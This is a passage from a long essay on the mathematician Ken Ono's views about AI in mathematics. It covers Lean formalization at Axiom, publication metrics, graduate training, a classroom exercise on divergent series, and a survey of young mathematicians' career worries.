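*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes another formalization that Axiom released on 4 November, of a reference work on algebraic geometry about 7,500 pages long. In May a Google DeepMind researcher, Thang Luong, had told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize". Six months later, much more can be formalized, and Ono's remark that verification is expensive is out of date too. Partly because of his own company, it is getting easier to check whether a proof is correct, but not to decide what the result is worth.

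### Axiom's business and Ono's share in it

Ono owns shares in Axiom, which gives him a financial interest in the idea that AI needs a checker. He also draws a salary, which he told Physics Today is similar to his former pay at Virginia. The magazine first published the interview on 29 April and reported that Ono said he had no equity in the company, which investors had by then valued at $1.6 billion. The editors corrected this on 1 May, after Ono clarified that he did have shares, but did not explain how the mistake arose.

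Proof-checking tools are unlikely to make money from theorems about groups, but according to Physics Today, similar tools could check computer code, which AI now writes faster than people can debug. Harmonic, Math Inc and Google DeepMind are working on the same kind of verification.

Ono told Hoo You Know that a few years ago he would have justified pure mathematics as a search for beauty and truth, but that ChatGPT has changed his answer. He now says that mathematicians' "incessant need to prove the claims they make" is exactly what developers need when they teach models to check their work.

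He is right about the need, but he gives pure mathematicians rather too much credit. According to the Boston Review essay, programs like Lean descend from tools for verifying software and hardware, and for a long time most mathematicians took little interest in them. Mathematicians also don't usually meet the standard of proof they profess, which is the standard AI developers need. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, said on the panel in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* that "you know what's right long before you fill in all the details". The history of the Unbalanced Group Theorem suggests that some details don't get filled in.

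### Counting papers

Ono told Physics Today that he was not advocating the removal of people from adjudication, and that science, law and policy still need people to "set the dials". He was firmest in rejecting the number of papers as a measure. Some scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't, he said, and "I don't champion that."

He did not name his source, but the figure almost certainly comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a study by the sociologist James Evans and colleagues, later published in Nature. They examined 41.3 million papers and used a language model to identify the AI-assisted ones. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

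The study compares two groups of scientists, so the factor of three is not simply the effect of AI. Ambitious scientists with large teams may have adopted it sooner. According to Physics World, the data go back to 1980 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, so they include AI much older than ChatGPT and leave out mathematics. Still, the study gives Ono a better argument than the one he used. Individual scientists gained, but research as a whole narrowed because AI-assisted work was concentrated in areas that already had plenty of data. A department that rewarded paper counts would also be rewarding this narrowing.

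Other mathematicians share his dislike of such measures. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said on the Quanta Magazine panel that there are Fields medallists with an h-index (a score based on citations) of "four or something", though he admitted that this is hard to explain to a dean. Axiom, Ono's employer, advertises its formalization by the number of lines, and Huxiu compared it with the Linux kernel, though counting lines is no better a way to judge a proof than counting papers is to judge a career.

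Ono has said much less about what should replace the numbers. He didn't discuss authorship, refereeing or hiring with Physics Today. He did say that he doesn't mind companies training models on the papers he posts freely online, but that he wants compensation for his commercial books, one of which is part of a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic.

What Ono and his colleagues do is the closest he comes to a position on credit. Cureton and colleagues name only people as contributors, and the paper on the Chen–Gendron conjecture does not list AxiomProver as an author but describes its part in an appendix. This practice is clear enough when a machine does a separate job, but it is less help to Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, who got a new idea from reading a proof by a Google model. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?" he asked in Quanta Magazine's *The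 AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

### Journals, and proofs that nobody understands

Joel David Hamkins of Notre Dame told Quanta Magazine that he despaired of an "ocean of slop that is overwhelming our journal systems". Vakil expects strangers to email him AI-generated proofs and does not plan to check them. "It's not fun," he said on the panel.

Lean could help a great deal with checking proofs. No mathematician can verify every result she needs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians therefore tend to trust people they know and journals they respect, which is hard on outsiders. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT in April 2026 to solve one of Paul Erdős's problems. His collaborator Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, then certified the solution in Lean with Math Inc's software, so nobody had to take Price's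 word for it.

Journals could demand a Lean version of every paper, but the Boston Review essay asks how anyone would know that the formal version expresses the same understanding as the readable one. A more practical problem is that a Lean requirement would screen out wrong papers but not correct, dull ones, so editors would still have to find people willing to judge the rest. Ono wants humans to stay involved in adjudication, but he has not said where these people will come from.

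The essay's author, a number theorist who helped draft a code of ethics for AI and mathematics, has a deeper objection to companies like Axiom, which the essay names. The author sees mathematics as a "gift economy", in which people share reasons freely because they want to understand. Companies, in this view, want to mechanize reasoning for money, and understanding has no commercial value to them. Proof checkers verify logic, but "they do not make us wiser". Axiom can fairly answer that it has put its 43.1 million lines online for anyone to use, which addresses the complaint about sharing but does little for understanding.

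Venkatesh makes a related point that does not involve economics. He told Quanta Magazine that AI could take away mathematicians' direct experience of understanding, and on the July panel he doubted that proof was the central activity of mathematics. He sees doing mathematics as closer to telling a story, with proofs as part of the grammar. If he is right, a perfect proof checker would solve a smaller problem than Ono suggests.

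András Juhász of Oxford gives the best reply, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He would preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. Some evidence supports his view. Kontorovich described how an AI disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, and how a week later people used its ideas to settle an apparently unrelated problem. Those mathematicians could learn from the AI because they were able to read its argument.

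People can also learn from formalizing proofs. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins, whom the Boston Review essay cites, argues that it shows how much "invisible mathematics" a proof on paper hides, and she uses it with undergraduates. But people learn this mostly by doing the translation themselves, and at Axiom software now does most of it.

The same essay described a million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis as many mathematicians' nightmare. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that some five months later, Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and his huge Lean file. The proof is correct. Ono told Physics Today that asking a question, taking the answer and stopping there would be "a huge erosion of skills". By that standard, the work on the Riemann hypothesis has only started, since it will be a long time before many people understand the proof.

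## Training students when AI can do the exercises

Today's students will one day have to make sense of proofs like that one. They learn by working through much easier proofs, which AI can do for them. In 2025, Ono told Scientific American that large language models were in some ways "already outperforming most of our best graduate students in the world". Yang-Hui He said in the same article that o4-mini did what a very good graduate student would do, and more.

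These were impressions rather than measurements. Ono was more specific in April 2026, when he told Physics Today that a beginning graduate student would need three or four months, maybe a year, to discuss a research problem at the level o4-mini reached immediately. This is easy to believe, since students spend much of their first year reading papers that the model could already draw on.

But a supervisor puts in that year to help the student start becoming a mathematician. Ono told the magazine that AI may be replacing "a large part of the heavy lift that was routine to us anyway". Proving a lemma is routine for Ono after thirty years, but a student does it to learn how. An unnamed mathematician at a leading research university told Quanta Magazine that AI might speed up serious researchers while preventing "us from making more mathematical researchers".

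### How worried Ono is

Ono's statements about education seem contradictory. In the interview filmed in Berkeley in May 2025, he told Epoch AI that he was "deeply worried about what AI will do to universities, both positive and negative". Around the same time, Kamran reported that Ono was "not worried about the future of education". In April 2026, Ono told Quanta Magazine that he saw "a rosy picture" for mathematical research but was "deeply concerned" about AI's role in work and in "training at all levels".

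The profile is the exception, but the words "not worried" are Kamran's, not Ono's. Ono says, "Don't be afraid here at the University of Virginia", because people there are thinking hard about how to future-proof education, which he calls a challenge because AI is developing so fast. He was then an adviser to the provost and was talking to a university publication, which left him little room to be gloomier. In the Berkeley interview, too, he called himself an optimist and compared AI to the personal computer, which he said had reinvented industries that it should have killed. Up to April 2026, then, his statements differ mostly in emphasis and audience.

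Ono was more pessimistic when he spoke to students in September 2026. In 2025 he had worried about what universities should teach, but now he doubted whether there would be a profession to train for. "You need to brace," he told the students, according to Quanta Magazine. The audience kept interrupting his slides with questions, and one student said, "I'm not entirely sure what our takeaway is supposed to be."

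### What he would change

Ono told Epoch AI that instructors have to rethink the value of the exercises they set, because AI can easily do large chunks of them. He said instructors should ask how much the skills that students gain from each exercise matter. A student who works out twenty integrals by hand gets practice in seeing which method fits, which may be useful for a whole career, even though nobody needs the answers. Ono is asking the right question, but he doesn't answer it for any particular exercise.

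Ono would let students use AI to help them analyse what separates a correct proof from a faulty one, or to help make a working but "wonky" proof clean and compact. In his example, the student has already struggled and found a proof before using AI. This seems the right order, but tidying up a proof is also part of the training. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) describes a typical PhD before AI as two years of courses and exams, two years of research and nine months of writing up, during which the student learned how to organize an argument.

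Ono also told Scientific American that nurturing creativity in higher education would be a key to keeping mathematics going. He has described how experienced mathematicians arrive at good questions, but that description is far from being a course that teaches students to do it. He admitted to YesPress that "we are not good at teaching" how to connect concepts deeply.

Ono told Physics Today that current models of education make no sense because they depend on certification and grades, while "knowledge has become cheap". He wants university presidents and provosts to stop trying to preserve the system and to redesign the curriculum "so that what is truly human is what we are training".

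Ono told Kamran that he doesn't care about grades, though he recognises that they are necessary, and his own 2.7 average didn't stop him. But graduate schools and employers use grades to choose between people they have never met, and he hasn't said what they should use instead. Students also still need to learn the subject even when AI makes knowledge easy to get, because a student who knows no number theory can't tell whether a model's answer in number theory is any good.

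Some university leaders had started work on this before Ono's appeal. MIT's provost, chancellor and faculty chair set up a committee on AI in teaching, learning and research training in January 2026. In *AI and education* (August 2026), MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, urged everyone to read the committee's final report and called the moment a watershed for all of higher education.

### A lesson with a mistake in it

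Ono's most useful teaching advice is an exercise he already uses in Math 3000, Virginia's introduction to proofs. He warns students on the first day that in one class he will "spout off garbage". Their homework is to find and correct every mistake he made.

The example he gave Epoch AI was an infinite sum. The published transcript garbles the algebra and has him adding up all the positive integers, 1 + 2 + 3 + ..., for which the trick he describes doesn't work. What follows is a reconstruction that uses the powers of 2 instead. Start with

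S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

and double every term:

2S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...

Everything after the first 2 is S again. So 2S = 2 + S, and S = 2, which is correct. Now do the same with

T = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ...

Doubling T gives 2T = 2 + 4 + 8 + ..., which is T without its first term. So 2T = T − 1, and T = −1. The same algebra as before now gives a negative value for a sum of positive numbers.

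To find the mistake, stop each series after ten terms. The first ten terms of T add up to 1,023. Twice that is 2,046, which is 1,023 − 1 plus a leftover of 1,024, the doubled last term. The infinite version ignored this leftover, and the more terms one takes, the bigger it gets. The first series has a leftover too, but after ten terms it is only 1/512, and it shrinks towards zero. The algebra treats S and T as ordinary numbers, and only S is one. (In the 2-adic numbers, a system from number theory in which high powers of 2 count as small, the second leftover shrinks as well, and −1 is the right answer.)

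The first proof reached the right answer but was incomplete because it didn't show that the series converges, meaning that its running totals approach a fixed number. The exercise teaches students to look for unstated assumptions even when the answer is correct. Anyone who reads AI proofs needs this habit. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests a similar approach for oral exams, where examiners can ask where a proof uses one of its hypotheses and what goes wrong without it.

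The homework's obvious weakness is that a chatbot can find the mistake, which is a standard one. Students learn something only if they look for it themselves, preferably in class. The exercise is also in some tension with Ono's new job at Axiom, because a Lean version of either argument would need a proof of convergence before the algebra could be used. If Axiom succeeds, mathematicians will have less need to catch such errors by eye, and the best reason for setting the exercise will be that it helps students understand infinite sums.

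### Homework and effort

Ono was fairly relaxed about cheating in 2025. He told Epoch AI that people at Virginia had once worried about whether the company Chegg was doing students' homework, and later about whether students would still learn to write, but that "we've adapted to that". Joel David Hamkins has had more trouble adapting in mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine in April 2026 that he used to assign quite a bit of homework but can't any more, because AI writes a substantial fraction of what students hand in. "I don't want to be the AI cop," he said. He now thinks everything has to happen in class, in quizzes and other supervised work.

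Supervised quizzes in class deal with the cheating, but students taking a quiz can't spend a whole weekend stuck on one problem, which is what most of research feels like. A doctoral student also can't write a thesis in a supervised classroom.

Terence Tao of UCLA told the magazine that AI can instantly solve many of the problems he and his colleagues assign, which can discourage students from "building up their mental muscles". Quizzes don't address this worry, since even an honest student may wonder why she should bother. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, quotes a student who used to be really motivated but now says, "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all."

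Ono comes closest to an answer in a remark to Physics Today. He said that children will sing out loud without any talent because they love music, and he thinks AI can help people get some of that back. That might work for a student who already loves mathematics, but probably not for one who takes calculus because an engineering degree requires it.

Tao is less protective of routine work in research. At an OpenAI event in March 2026, he said that mathematicians can now hand AI some of the very tedious things they might once have forced on their graduate students. Ono would hand it lemmas. But tedious work can also be a student's way into the subject. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes an anonymous respondent whose first paper came about because an older graduate student needed someone to do "simple but tedious" computations.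 AI could have done them without much trouble. The respondent got a research project, learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD.

### What a supervisor could use

Suppose a second-year student needs a lemma that a model can prove in ten minutes. Ono would have her supervisor ask what she would learn by proving it. If the technique is new to her, she should prove the lemma herself and perhaps use AI afterwards to look for gaps. If she has already proved five like it, she can leave it to the model. This is sensible, though most good supervisors would think of it themselves. It is harder to know which techniques a mathematician will still need by the time she graduates, and Ono gives no guidance on that.

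Ono also hasn't said what a thesis is for. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that mathematicians used to treat a thesis as a reasonable sign that its author could work independently. If AI can supply much of the work, examiners need some other sign. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* suggests that departments normally keep timed qualifying exams free of AI and require students to defend any AI-assisted work in their dissertations. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that hiring and graduate education rely more on talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring, so that papers alone are no longer decisive.

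These proposals suit Ono's emphasis on judgment, and a supervisor could act on them next week. They also take up a lot of professors' time. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which sets out what 32 mathematicians agreed in October, acknowledges that many of the changes it proposes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. Ono is therefore right to involve presidents and provosts, who decide how much teaching time a department gets.

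Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), by a group of symplectic geometers, comes closest to Ono's views on research questions. It insists that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and that handing this decision to a machine is "never acceptable". Ono predicted that AI wouldn't be able to make this decision, whereas the geometers forbid students and supervisors to delegate it, a safer position if he is wrong. The geometers concede that their guidelines may soon be obsolete. Ono's advice may be too, as most of it dates from before the summer of 2026.

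### The Education Board

Ono's one official way to influence curricula is his seat on the Mathematical Sciences Education Board of the US National Academies, which advise the country on science. The Academies announced the board in January 2025 in a call for members, *MSEB Nominations* (2025). That May, Ono told Epoch AI that the board had about 20 members, including Ravi Vakil, and would think about education from kindergarten to postdoctoral work.

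The board has little to show so far. The National Academies' *Mathematical Sciences Education Board* page describes a broad remit and names the Gates Foundation as sponsor, but lists no publications. The National Academies' *How Are Countries Integrating Data Science, Computational Thinking and AI in K-12* reports that Ono joined a panel to launch the proceedings of a February 2026 workshop on school mathematics in 17 countries, but doesn't describe the workshop as the board's work.

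Some of what the National Academies have published is consistent with Ono's view. In *Keynote 2* (2026), Junaid Mubeen argues that students turn to AI because most mathematics classes don't arouse their curiosity and grading emphasizes correct answers. He thinks a ban won't work. The Academies are also studying how to modernize mathematics from the start of high school to the second year of college. In May, Laursen told colleagues to watch for the study's findings (*NASEM study underway*, 2026).

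None of this deals with doctoral training. Twenty-four mathematicians, including Vakil, met at Harvard in September and wrote recommendations for PhD programs. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) doesn't list Ono among the participants.

### What young mathematicians say

Brandenberger and colleagues, all at MIT, wanted to hear from people without secure jobs. They ran an anonymous online survey from 17 September to 8 October 2026, distributing it mostly by asking colleagues at other universities to pass it on. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them from graduate students and the rest from postdocs. Of the respondents, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months.

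DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents felt less motivated to do research, and that over half of those who used AI in their research didn't enjoy it. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

Brandenberger and colleagues describe their survey as an informal temperature check, not rigorous data collection. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. The 69.9% would also include someone whose chance of staying had slipped from 90% to 85%, so it doesn't mean that 70% are about to leave. The mood is probably worse now, though, because almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

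Several respondents describe problems that a new curriculum wouldn't solve. One uses AI for technical lemmas "more than I would like", though that is the job Ono would give it. Ono told Physics Today that AI makes it easier to enter a new field, but 62% of those who answered a question about AI subscriptions pay for their own. One respondent feared a "class struggle" on the job market between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't.

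Another respondent wanted institutions to give "guidance instead of platitudes". A third imagined a university administrator choosing between AI credit for a professor and a postdoc grant that costs twenty times as much, and had "no faith in admin to make the right decision". In his call to action, Ono asked the people who run universities to rethink what they teach, but he said nothing about keeping the jobs.
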